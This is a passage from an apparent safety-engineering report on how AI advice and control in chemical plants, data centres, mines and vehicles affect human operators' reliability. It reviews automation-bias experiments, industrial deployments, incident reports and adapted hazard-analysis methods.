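Suppose the alarm sounds at 160 °C, the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute, and the operator has to slow the heating before 180 °C, which leaves ten minutes. In a real runaway the rise accelerates, so the last few degrees take less time than the first. The times below are assumed for two operators, one who has run the reactor all shift and one who has watched a model run it.

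| Step | What it requires | Ran the reactor | Watched the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | An operator within earshot, and an alarm that stands out from the others | 1 min | 2 min |
| Understand the cause | Readings the operator can trust, and a recent picture of the plant | 3 min | 7 min |
| Decide to stop the feed | A clear instruction, and the authority to lose a batch | 1 min | 2 min |
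| Close the valve | A valve within reach that the fault has not disabled | 1 min | 1 min |
| Wait for the heating to slow | A reaction that responds to the loss of feed | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | | 7 min | 13 min |

One operator finishes with three minutes to spare and the other finishes three minutes late. Most of the difference comes from how long each takes to understand the cause, which is where Bainbridge expected operators to have difficulty.

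A model that detects the loss of cooling 5 minutes before the alarm would give both operators 15 minutes, which is enough even for the slower one. But the reactor's model misses 5% of upsets. Then the operator has only the 10 minutes after the alarm, and an operator who has come to depend on the early warning will respond too late.

Average times can also mislead. If the faster operator needs seven minutes on average but takes longer than ten in one case in five, the failure probability is at least 0.2.

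### Loss of awareness and automation bias

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether automation slows people down in this way. They gave participants a navigation task with an expert system to help, at five levels from manual control to full automation. When the expert system failed, participants who had relied on more automation took longer to make decisions. They had perceived the information on the screen but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to participants passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out, and found a smaller loss when participants had kept part of the decision for themselves. The task was much simpler than running a reactor, so the experiment supports the longer time for understanding in the table but does not show how many minutes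 to add.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without adequate checking, or to miss an event because the system didn't report it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both forms in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simplified flight simulator in which the gauges were always right, and half of them also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% of the time for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, about 65% of its users followed it.

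These figures matter for any calculation that multiplies the model's failure rate by the operator's. Suppose a model misses 5% of events and an operator working alone would miss 3%. If the two were independent, the probability of both missing an event would be 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015. But if the operator misses 41% of the events that the model misses, as the students did, the two have a common-cause failure even without a physical connection, and the probability is 0.05 × 0.41 ≈ 0.02, or about 14 times as high.

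A more dependable model can make human supervision worse. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. Participants detected 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but 33% when it stayed constant.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a setting closer to industry, in which 24 participants controlled a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants generally looked at too little of the available information to verify the diagnoses. Those who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least, but poor checking did not always lead to an error.

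Professional experience only partly protects against automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all experience groups were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%. Radiologists and control room operators do different jobs, but the result suggests that automation bias is not limited to students.

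### Do people and automation do better together?

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis to see how the degree of automation affects performance. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the system functioned. When it failed, they performed worse and were less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Among the four AI roles, that boundary lies roughly between information and advice. This evidence suggests that advice can already weaken a person's ability to cope without the system, even though the person still decides and a company might therefore see advice as a cautious first step.

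Researchers dispute whether the pattern holds for professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and reported no such pattern in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. Trained crews with good displays may well be able to avoid the loss, so a company that employs such crews has reason to test them instead of assuming the loss will occur. But the nuclear result is weak evidence that one less skilled person supervising an AI could also avoid it.

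*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
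| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People generally did better with AI than without it, but when the AI alone was already better than the people, involving them generally made the result worse. These losses occurred mainly in tasks where participants had to choose between options, as an operator does after an alarm.

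For a safeguard, however, average accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose a model gives the right advice 95% of the time. The operator wrongly rejects 10% of the good advice and correctly rejects 30% of the bad. The share of correct decisions falls to

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87

so by this measure the operator has made things worse. But the share of bad advice that gets through has fallen from 5% to 3.5%. If rejecting good advice costs a batch and accepting bad advice bursts a vessel, the plant is safer with the operator, though a reduction of 30% is far from the tenfold reduction that the usual credit assumes.

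Few of these experiments resembled industrial work, and most participants had no information that the AI lacked. The +0.46 is therefore the more relevant figure for an operator who can hear the pump or knows about the contractor. Companies can check what their operator can observe that the model cannot. If there is nothing, the operator can hardly be expected to catch the model's errors.

### An experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant

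*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most directly relevant experiment, which compared people with and without AI recommendations in a simulated control room. The simulated plant makes 10,000 kilograms of formaldehyde solution an hour by reacting methanol with air. Both groups had the same plant displays, alarm list and on-screen procedures, and the AI group also had a box with suggestions.

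Two models generated the contents of the box. The researchers built the first, a probabilistic model, from physical equations and expert knowledge. It identified the fault and selected the relevant steps of the procedure. The second, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), calculated the exact setting for a valve or pump. The box showed the participant that setting if it fell inside a range from the probabilistic model, and otherwise showed only the range. For example, if the range was 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, the box could recommend a nitrogen flow of 5.6.

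Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

1. The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, and the participant has to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The backup starts slowly, so the participant has to reduce the pump power in the meantime to keep the tank pressure from falling too fast.
3. A cooling water control fails and sets off a flood of alarms. The control room cannot repair it, so the participant has to call the supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator works on the fault.

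The paper reports 47 participants, but its two groups, 23 without AI and 25 with it, add up to 48. The researchers recorded the participants' actions, eye movements and pulse, gave them questionnaires on workload and awareness, and questioned them about the plant during the scenarios. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), another paper on this experiment, tested which differences in workload and awareness were statistically significant.

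| Measure | Group with AI, compared with the group without |
|---|---|
| Time to react and to recover | Shorter |
| Accuracy of the settings | Higher |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Recovery and final state of the plant | Nearly the same |
| Workload, by questionnaire | Lower, but the total score did not differ significantly |
| Awareness, by questionnaire afterwards | Lower, but not significantly |
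| Awareness, by questions during the scenario | Significantly lower |

The participants with AI were faster and more precise but understood less of what was happening. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that operators may become less aware as they come to depend too much on the guidance. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, because during critical alarms the participants with AI looked mainly at the suggestions and the controls, and less at the procedures.

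The summaries of the experiment are more favourable than its results. In their abstract, Abbas and colleagues claim that awareness increased with AI, but in the results they report that it was lower. They also report better overall performance without AI in the results, but better performance with AI in the discussion. The journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), warns of reduced awareness and over-reliance in its introduction, but its abstract still claims a gain in awareness. A manager who read only the abstracts would wrongly conclude that AI increased operators' awareness, which is what matters most when the AI fails.

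The claim of a lower workload is also weak. Only one of the six parts of the workload questionnaire, frustration, differed significantly. With six parts and a total score to compare, one such difference could easily arise by chance.

Within the AI group, participants who followed the suggested settings more closely tended to have better awareness and recover faster. This does not show that following the AI improves awareness, because people who understood the plant better may have found the suggestions easier to follow.

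The researchers acknowledge that their participants were students without expert knowledge and that they simulated only one plant. Experienced operators might depend less on the suggestions, or need them less. The scenarios also lasted less than twenty minutes, which is too short for anybody to lose skills or become bored.

A more serious limit for judging the operator as a safeguard is that the researchers treated the AI's recommended settings as the best possible ones. They measured how well people performed with good advice, but not how often those people would have caught bad advice. Finding that out would require repeating the experiment with a wrong recommendation in one scenario and comparing the results with those of people who had no AI.

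### Predicting when an operator will fail

If awareness can fall without anybody noticing, a warning that an operator is about to fail would help. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, looked for one in the records that a control system keeps anyway, such as the number of alarms and the screens an operator opens. They used the same simulator and scenarios as the earlier experiment, recruited 92 people, mainly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87. Two of their four groups appear to come from that experiment, so the results on AI are a further analysis rather than an independent confirmation.

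Each group had more support than the one before. The first had a plain alarm list and paper procedures. The next had prioritised alarms, which separate critical alarms from less important ones. The third also had its procedures on the screen, and the last had AI suggestions as well.

In the two easier scenarios, the AI group was faster and had fewer alarms than the group with on-screen procedures. In the alarm flood, the AI did not significantly reduce errors, whereas prioritising the alarms did. The researchers then fitted two statistical models to the data, which gave these chances of success in the alarm flood:

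| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Plain alarms, paper procedures | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures and AI | 0.31 | 0.45 |

People did best with prioritised alarms on paper according to the Bayesian network, but with AI according to logistic regression. Amazu and colleagues suggest that simple, familiar tools may be better in very complex situations, but the groups, with about 22 people each, were too small to tell. In both models, the plain alarm list was worst and most participants failed in most set-ups. Even the best figure, 0.52, means failing about half the time, compared with one time in ten under the usual credit. The participants were students in a scenario designed to be difficult, so the figure does not apply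 directly to a real plant. The same people almost always succeeded in the first scenario, which shows how much the result depends on the situation.

The Bayesian network predicted success or failure correctly in 89.5% of cases. Participants succeeded in about 72% of all cases, so always predicting success would be right that often. Going by the network's own success rates, predicting failure in the alarm flood and success in the other scenarios would be right about 82% of the time. The behavioural data therefore added perhaps seven percentage points to its accuracy. The network also missed 22% of the failures.

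The number of alarms was the best predictor, but the researchers counted alarms over the whole scenario, including those set off by mistakes the participant had already made. A warning in a control room has to come while there is still time to help, so it must rely on the first few minutes of data. Abbas and colleagues report that their method predicted failures in the alarm flood well in advance and with 95.8% accuracy, but they have not yet tested whether acting on such a prediction prevents the failure.

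### Turning working conditions into a failure probability

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely a person is to fail at a particular task under particular conditions. A widely used method is SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US nuclear regulator. It starts from a failure probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies these by factors for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training and experience, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and how the organisation manages work.

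Take the operator who has run the reactor all shift. Stress is high, which doubles both figures, and everything else is normal:

0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × 2 = 0.022

The operator who has watched the model is under the same stress. Working out what the model has been doing makes the diagnosis moderately complex (a factor of 2), and the analyst rates the operator's practice as low (a factor of 10 for diagnosis and 3 for action). The diagnosis factors multiply to M = 2 × 2 × 10 = 40. With three or more unfavourable conditions, simple multiplication could produce a probability above 1, so SPAR-H uses a correction, in which b is the starting probability:

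P = bM / (b(M − 1) + 1) = 0.4 / 1.39 ≈ 0.29

The action adds 0.001 × 2 × 3 = 0.006, for a total of about 0.29, which is 13 times the other operator's figure. If the time is also barely adequate, which adds another factor of 10 to the diagnosis, the total rises to about 0.8.

A company can use the method to compare improvements. Suppose a better display lowers the interface factor to 0.5. The second operator's figure, after the correction, then falls from 0.29 to about 0.17. If regular practice instead restores the training factor to normal, the figure falls to about 0.04. Practice therefore looks like the better improvement here, as Bainbridge would have expected.

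The figures are less exact than they look because the factors rest largely on expert judgement. None of the factors describes reliance on an AI component, so this analysis uses low practice and added complexity instead, and another analyst might reasonably choose differently. In studies that compared such predictions with the performance of nuclear crews in simulators, analysts who used the same method sometimes got quite different results. Amazu and colleagues add that analysts make these estimates before or after an event, so the figures are of little use for judging how a particular operator is coping during a given shift.

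The results also do not translate directly into credit for a safeguard. Under the rule that sets a floor of 0.1, the operator with a calculated 0.022 still counts as 0.1, because the calculation leaves out problems such as a faulty alarm or an operator who is away from the desk. The operator with 0.29 gets no credit. A company might lose the credit by letting a model run the reactor, even if it changes no alarms or valves.

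### Measures that keep the operator effective

Some of the most direct evidence supports prioritising alarms, which reduced errors in the simulated alarm flood. It helps operators notice the right alarm and doesn't require AI.

Training can reduce automation bias if it includes the automation's failures. Bahner and colleagues let some participants experience wrong diagnoses from an automated aid during training and only warned the others that these could occur. Those who experienced the failures checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly, although some still accepted a wrong one. For the reactor, the company could use a simulator in which the AI component occasionally misses a cooling failure or identifies the wrong pump as faulty.

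Returning control to operators from time to time also helps. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants detected more automation failures after a period of manual control in the middle of a monitoring task. A plant could have its operators run the reactor by hand on certain shifts. Manual operation has risks, so the company would have to choose a stable phase of production and keep the trip in service.

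People can also make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs of this kind with 199 participants and found that they reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least. An independent diagnosis also takes time. An operator with ten minutes to stop a runaway can't spend five of them on one, so the approach is better suited to slower work, such as planning next month's maintenance.

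Explanations are a popular remedy, but less evidence supports them. Across their 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from explaining the AI's output or displaying its confidence. An explanation may still help an operator who has the time and knowledge to check it against conditions in the plant. But a persuasive explanation can also make an operator more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

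None of these experiments showed that an operator who supervises AI fails less than one time in ten. A law or company rule that requires human oversight does not shorten the operator's response time. If the operator has too little time to respond, or no source of information apart from the AI, the company needs an automatic trip with its own sensor. The operator can still be useful in unforeseen cases without being the only safeguard against known ones.

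Most of the evidence also comes from sessions of a few hours at most, whereas operators may lose their skills over months or years. HSE plans to study part of this problem in ThinkSHARP, a 2026/27 project on how cognitive offloading, i.e. leaving mental work to a tool, affects human performance in major hazard and critical infrastructure industries. To be useful for risk calculations, such research would have to follow working operators over a long period and test them regularly, both with the AI switched off and with it giving wrong advice.

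## What happened when AI moved from advice to control

When a company lets an AI component act without operators' approval, the operators stop making routine decisions but usually still have to step in when something goes wrong. Google and the chemical company ENEOS Materials started with AI that gave advice and moved to control in steps, while mining companies replaced truck drivers with automated driving. Google, ENEOS and their suppliers reported their own results. Much of the evidence about the mines comes from the safety regulator.

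### Google's data-centre cooling

A data centre uses pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove heat from its servers. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe how Google and its AI company DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to find more efficient settings. One group predicted energy use, and two others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system would not recommend settings that broke the operating limits. Google turned the recommendations on and off at a live data centre and reported a 40% reduction in cooling energy.

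At that stage, managers decided whether to carry out the recommendations, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Gamble and Gao (2018) then announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system was directly controlling the cooling at several data centres. Their stated reason was effort rather than safety, since operators had told them that carrying out the recommendations took too much work and supervision. The direct system reviews the settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which is more than a person could check carefully.

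Google placed several limits on the system. The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against constraints set by operators. The local control system then checks each command against its own constraints, much like the reactor's limiter. Google also kept the AI to a narrower operating range, even though this reduced the savings. If the AI breaks a constraint, the cooling switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the site's conventional control rules then take over, so nobody has to run the chillers by hand.

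Gamble and Gao report energy savings of 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. The 30% is hard to compare with the 40% saved at the advice stage. The 40% comes from tests at one site, while the 30% is an average over several sites, based on a different measure of efficiency and achieved within the narrower operating range. Neither announcement gives the number of overheated servers, automatic switchovers or operator takeovers before and after the change. Google therefore showed that direct control could save energy within tight limits, but not that it was safer than advice.

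Google and DeepMind later tried the approach in other buildings with the equipment maker Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials at two sites. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one site was a university's chiller plant and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The AI set targets for the existing controllers and handed control back if it had no safe action. The developers trained it on existing data because trial and error in a live building would be expensive and unsafe. The survey treats the trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

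### A distillation column in Japan

The change at ENEOS Materials went further because the AI component sets the valves itself. It controls a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point, to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at the company's Yokkaichi plant. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control system maker Yokogawa, reports that operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and conventional controllers had failed to do both.

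The companies introduced the AI in stages:

1. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, and the AI learned to control the simulated column by trial and error.
2. Engineers checked its choices against past operating data and live readings.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. The AI then controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits.

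At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have received more than 17,000 recommendations over the six months. The published accounts don't include the number they rejected, which would be useful evidence of how often the AI was wrong and how well people caught its errors.

Yokogawa (2022) reported that the AI then ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and that people had to do little more than monitor it. The plant kept its interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment, and the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Control Global reports that Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

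The operators were less comfortable than the official results suggest. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several operators phoning during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. This is a problem if operators are supposed to act as a safeguard, because an unusual valve movement could be a new way of saving steam or the start of an upset, and an operator who phones for permission loses time to respond. The staff say the operators have since become comfortable with the AI, which could mean that they understand it better or that they question it less.

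Taking over from the AI is also harder at Yokkaichi than in Google's data centres. Conventional control could not run these two valves well, so an operator who stops the AI presumably has to go back to adjusting them by hand. Operators hired since 2022 may lack practice at this, a problem Bainbridge warned about. ENEOS has said it is interested in AI partly because experienced staff are retiring.

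Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the system after almost a year of testing, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant is smaller. Sakura reports that by 2026 the AI had worked for more than four years without model-related problems.

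Four years is about 35,000 hours. If none of them contained a dangerous failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of

3 / 35,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures an hour

or about one every 16 months. This is still more than eight times the 10⁻⁵ an hour that a safety analysis may assume for an ordinary control system. The true rate may be far lower, but one column can't show it. The calculation also counts maintenance shutdowns as running time, and assumes that "model-related problems" would include every dangerous command, even one that an interlock stopped.

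It is also unclear how many of those hours apply to the current model. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. In a later account, the company says a new version started after the scheduled shutdown in April 2022. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns or mean different things by "the same model". If Yokogawa replaced the model, the 35-day trial tested the earlier one.

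Yokogawa claims that the AI improved safety by relieving operators of manual work and preventing their errors. This is plausible, since operators who adjust two valves by hand day and night will sometimes make mistakes. But the company gives no figures for operator errors, alarms or interlock trips under either manual or AI control.

Yokogawa (2025) announced that the technology is now used at a larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated AI agents control operations. When there are several agents, engineers have to check combinations of commands as well as individual ones, because two commands that are acceptable on their own can conflict.

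### Driverless haul trucks in Western Australia

In mining, automation removes people from the equipment altogether. Driverless haul trucks carry ore or waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or dump, following roads mapped in a control system. Much of this technology is conventional software rather than a trained model, but it changes people's work in the same way. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper, cites a forecast of more than 1,800 autonomous trucks worldwide by the end of 2025.

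Removing drivers had a clear benefit when two trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in March 2019. According to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP’s Jimblebar hub*, one truck was loaded and travelling at 27 km/h, and the other was empty and travelling at 14 km/h on a slippery road. Nobody was hurt because neither truck had a driver. The same collision could have injured two drivers, although a driver who felt the wheels slip might have slowed down earlier. Some of the control room operators work in Perth, far from the mine. According to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, the regulator responded that control room operators must be competent and that somebody must verify local conditions.

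People still enter the area where driverless trucks operate, to water and repair the roads, operate excavators and recover broken-down vehicles. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision between a driverless truck and a water cart. A control room operator had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground, and the driver of the oncoming water cart did not expect the truck to turn. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries.

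A screen in the water cart showed the truck's path, but the cart's driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. A driver who meets another driver can watch for an indicator or use the radio, but here the cart driver's safety depended on a route that someone in the control room had just released. The regulator traced the accident to poor management of changes to the road map, a problem that no test of the truck's obstacle detection would have revealed.

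In another incident, the trucks stopped correctly and were still dangerous. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) covers two workers who went to recover two stationary trucks by hand after a communications trailer failed. The sequence, as WorkSafe Western Australia reconstructs it, was as follows:

1. Other vehicles nearby lost their connection, and the control system projected a "safety bubble" around them.
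2. The two trucks stopped because of the bubble. They had not lost their own connection.
3. Staff believed that none of the trucks could resume driving, and deactivated the disconnected vehicles in the system.
4. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared. The trucks returned to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward while the workers were about to climb aboard.

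One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way. The trucks were in "exception" mode, which is a temporary stop. People may approach only in "suspended" mode. Indicator lights showed which mode the trucks were in, but the workers did not notice them. The trucks also failed to detect a person about to board. Staff could override a critical safety function without realising what it was preventing, and earlier communication faults may have made them less wary.

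The regulator recommended safe states that people can recognise in the field, reliable networks, and a risk assessment wherever staff may override safety controls. It also suggested using remote control to move trucks, so that nobody has to climb aboard.

An autonomous truck hit an excavator at the Goonyella mine in Queensland. *Implications autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports that the chief inspector found no equipment defect and that the inspectorate told mines to review how they restart after communications outages.

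These hazards were already known. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, lists both a virtual intersection that nobody has created on the ground and the danger of approaching failed equipment. Under the code, companies should make driverless operations at least as safe as conventional ones, even if communications fail. Its preferred measures are to keep people and manned vehicles away from the trucks, for example with separate roads and controlled entrances, and to make equipment fail to a safe condition. Reportable incidents include a truck starting without an "all clear" but not a truck failing to start.

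Whether the mines became safer overall depends partly on how many people remain exposed. Suppose 20 truck drivers and five other people, such as water cart drivers, work in a pit at any time, and all face the same danger. If automation removes the truck drivers and nothing else changes, expected injuries fall by 80%. If it also triples the danger to each of the remaining five, expected injuries still fall by 40%. A company that reports only its total injuries would not show the increased danger to those five.

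### Two deaths outside routine operation

A person can also supervise a system that does the routine work. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the vehicle's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it lost her earlier path, so it could not predict where she was going. It recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency action for one second to avoid braking for false alarms, so the warning reached the operator 0.2 seconds before impact.

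Nobody can respond to a warning in 0.2 seconds, so the operator could have prevented the death only by seeing Herzberg without help. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid her or reduce the impact, but the operator had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. The NTSB named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors.

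Before the crash, Uber had made the operator more important by reducing the crew from two people to one and disabling the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo simulations cited by the NTSB, that braking system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The operator was therefore the last safeguard, and experiments on vigilance had long given reason to expect lapses of attention in such a task. After the crash, Uber returned to two operators and kept the Volvo system active.

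The second death happened in November 2023 at a vegetable sorting plant in Goseong, South Korea, where a robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. According to the news agency Yonhap, a technician from the robot's supplier was checking the robot's sensor before a test run, which the company had already postponed because of a sensor problem. The robot gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor, crushing his face and chest. News reports said the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box. The reports do not establish whether the robot used a trained model or which safeguards were active.

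The technician was there because the sensor might be faulty, so a safeguard that relied on the same sensor would have been least dependable then. A fence can keep everyone away from such a robot during production, but an inspector has to go inside the fence. The usual protection is to cut the power and lock the switch off. If a test needs power, a technician can use a hand-held control that stops the robot when released, and the arm is limited to 250 millimetres a second. A risk assessment that covers only normal production would not show whether the technician had either of these protections.

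### The role given to language models

Language models in plants have so far mostly been used further from the equipment. In November 2024, the utility PG&E announced a generative AI search tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon for its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The tool works at the information level, helping staff find information in the plant's technical documents. The engineering company thyssenkrupp Automation Engineering said in 2024 that it would adopt Siemens Industrial Copilot, which helps engineers write code for machine controllers, across its sites from 2025. Code written with the copilot can run a machine, so an error that the engineer overlooks may later reach the equipment, even though the copilot itself does not control it.

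There is little firm public evidence of a language-model agent directly controlling a working plant, and product names don't reliably indicate whether a system uses a language model. Yokogawa calls the "agents" at Fadhili autonomous control AI, the same term it uses for the reinforcement learning system at Yokkaichi. Their use at Fadhili is therefore not evidence that a language model can safely run a gas plant.

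A company can tell a model's actual role from its access rights. If the model's account can read alarms but not write to the control system, the model can only inform or advise. If the account can also change set points, the model has control, even if the supplier calls it an assistant.

### Comparing safety before and after

Company announcements and accident reports have opposite biases. Companies have a reason to publish successful trials but little reason to disclose that they switched an AI off. A regulator's incident report describes a failure and omits the thousands of trips on which nothing happened. Neither source gives an accident rate, which requires the number of accidents and the hours of exposure. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, a Curtin University thesis, compares incident causes with mineworkers' experiences, but it covers only one site.

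Other things change when a company introduces AI. Mines that buy driverless trucks build separate roads and control entrances, and some of those measures would also protect people from trucks with drivers. Without a similar mine for comparison that improved its roads but kept its drivers, nobody can tell how much of the benefit comes from the automation.

Serious accidents are too rare at one plant to compare AI with manual control, so a company would have to count smaller events, such as interlock trips. A drop in these can also be due to chance. Suppose a column has ten trips in its last year of manual control and five in its first year with AI. If the true rate had stayed the same, a split of the 15 trips at least this favourable to the AI would still occur about 15% of the time. The company would need data from more years or more columns to be confident of an improvement.

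It could also switch between AI and manual control every few weeks, as the cooling trials did with their two controllers, and record alarms and trips as well as energy use. This would separate the effect of the AI from many other changes at the plant. But it would not reveal the loss of skill that critics of automation worry about, because running the column by hand every few weeks keeps operators in practice.

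## Do established risk assessment methods find these hazards?

A company can count trips and accidents only after it has switched on an AI component. Before that, it has to look for hazards through analysis, usually with methods that engineers developed decades ago for pumps, valves and relays. Safety specialists disagree about whether those methods are good enough for AI.

Chambers, of HSE's Science Division, proposes adapting established risk assessment methods to AI. He argues that the methods suit equipment that behaves predictably, so analysts who use them can overlook problems such as drift, gaps in the training data and deliberate manipulation of the inputs. But industry already knows the methods, and he thinks ordinary safety engineers could apply adapted versions with AI specialists.

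Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that engineers have made attempts to extend the established methods to software, but "none have been successful in practice". She is an engineer at MIT and the leading advocate of an alternative based on systems theory. She argues that the established methods assume accidents start with a failed component, whereas software usually causes harm by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous.

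Uber's test vehicle is an example, because its one-second delay before emergency braking worked as programmed. Leveson's example from the process industry is the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, where features that designers had deliberately built into the control software made the reaction harder for operators to control.

The older methods can account for a model that misses a person, because they can treat it as a failed component. The dispute is mainly about accidents in which no component fails.

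### HAZOP, FMECA and fault trees

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of about five or six people reviews a design one section at a time. They combine a parameter, such as flow, with guide words, such as "no", "more" or "reverse". At the reactor, "no" and "flow" would lead them to consider a loss of cooling water and discuss its causes, its consequences and the existing safeguards.

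In failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail, work out how each failure would affect the whole system, and rank the failures. They often rank them by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Without the formal ranking, the method is called FMEA.

A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to its causes, which analysts join with AND and OR gates. If a vehicle hits someone only when its camera misses them (probability 0.05) and its bumper switch also fails (0.01), the AND gate multiplies the two probabilities to get 0.0005. If either of two faults is enough to cause the accident, the OR gate roughly adds their probabilities.

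### HSE's study of a self-driving factory vehicle

Chambers tried adapted versions of these methods on a small flatbed vehicle that carries materials and finished parts between machines. An AI component uses data from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to make all steering and speed decisions. The vehicle has no guide wires or magnetic tracks to follow, and people, pallets and other vehicles move around it. Chambers calls the worksheets conceptual, and the study does not necessarily reflect HSE policy.

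For the HAZOP he adds guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". A row for the navigation system looks like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Sensor input |
| Guide word | Misinterpretation |
| Deviation | The vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space |
| Possible causes | Glare, or a change in the sensor's calibration |
| Consequences | Collision with people or structures, production stoppage |
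| Existing safeguards | Remote override by a person, emergency stop buttons |
| Recommendations | Check the sensor data in real time, test in all likely conditions |

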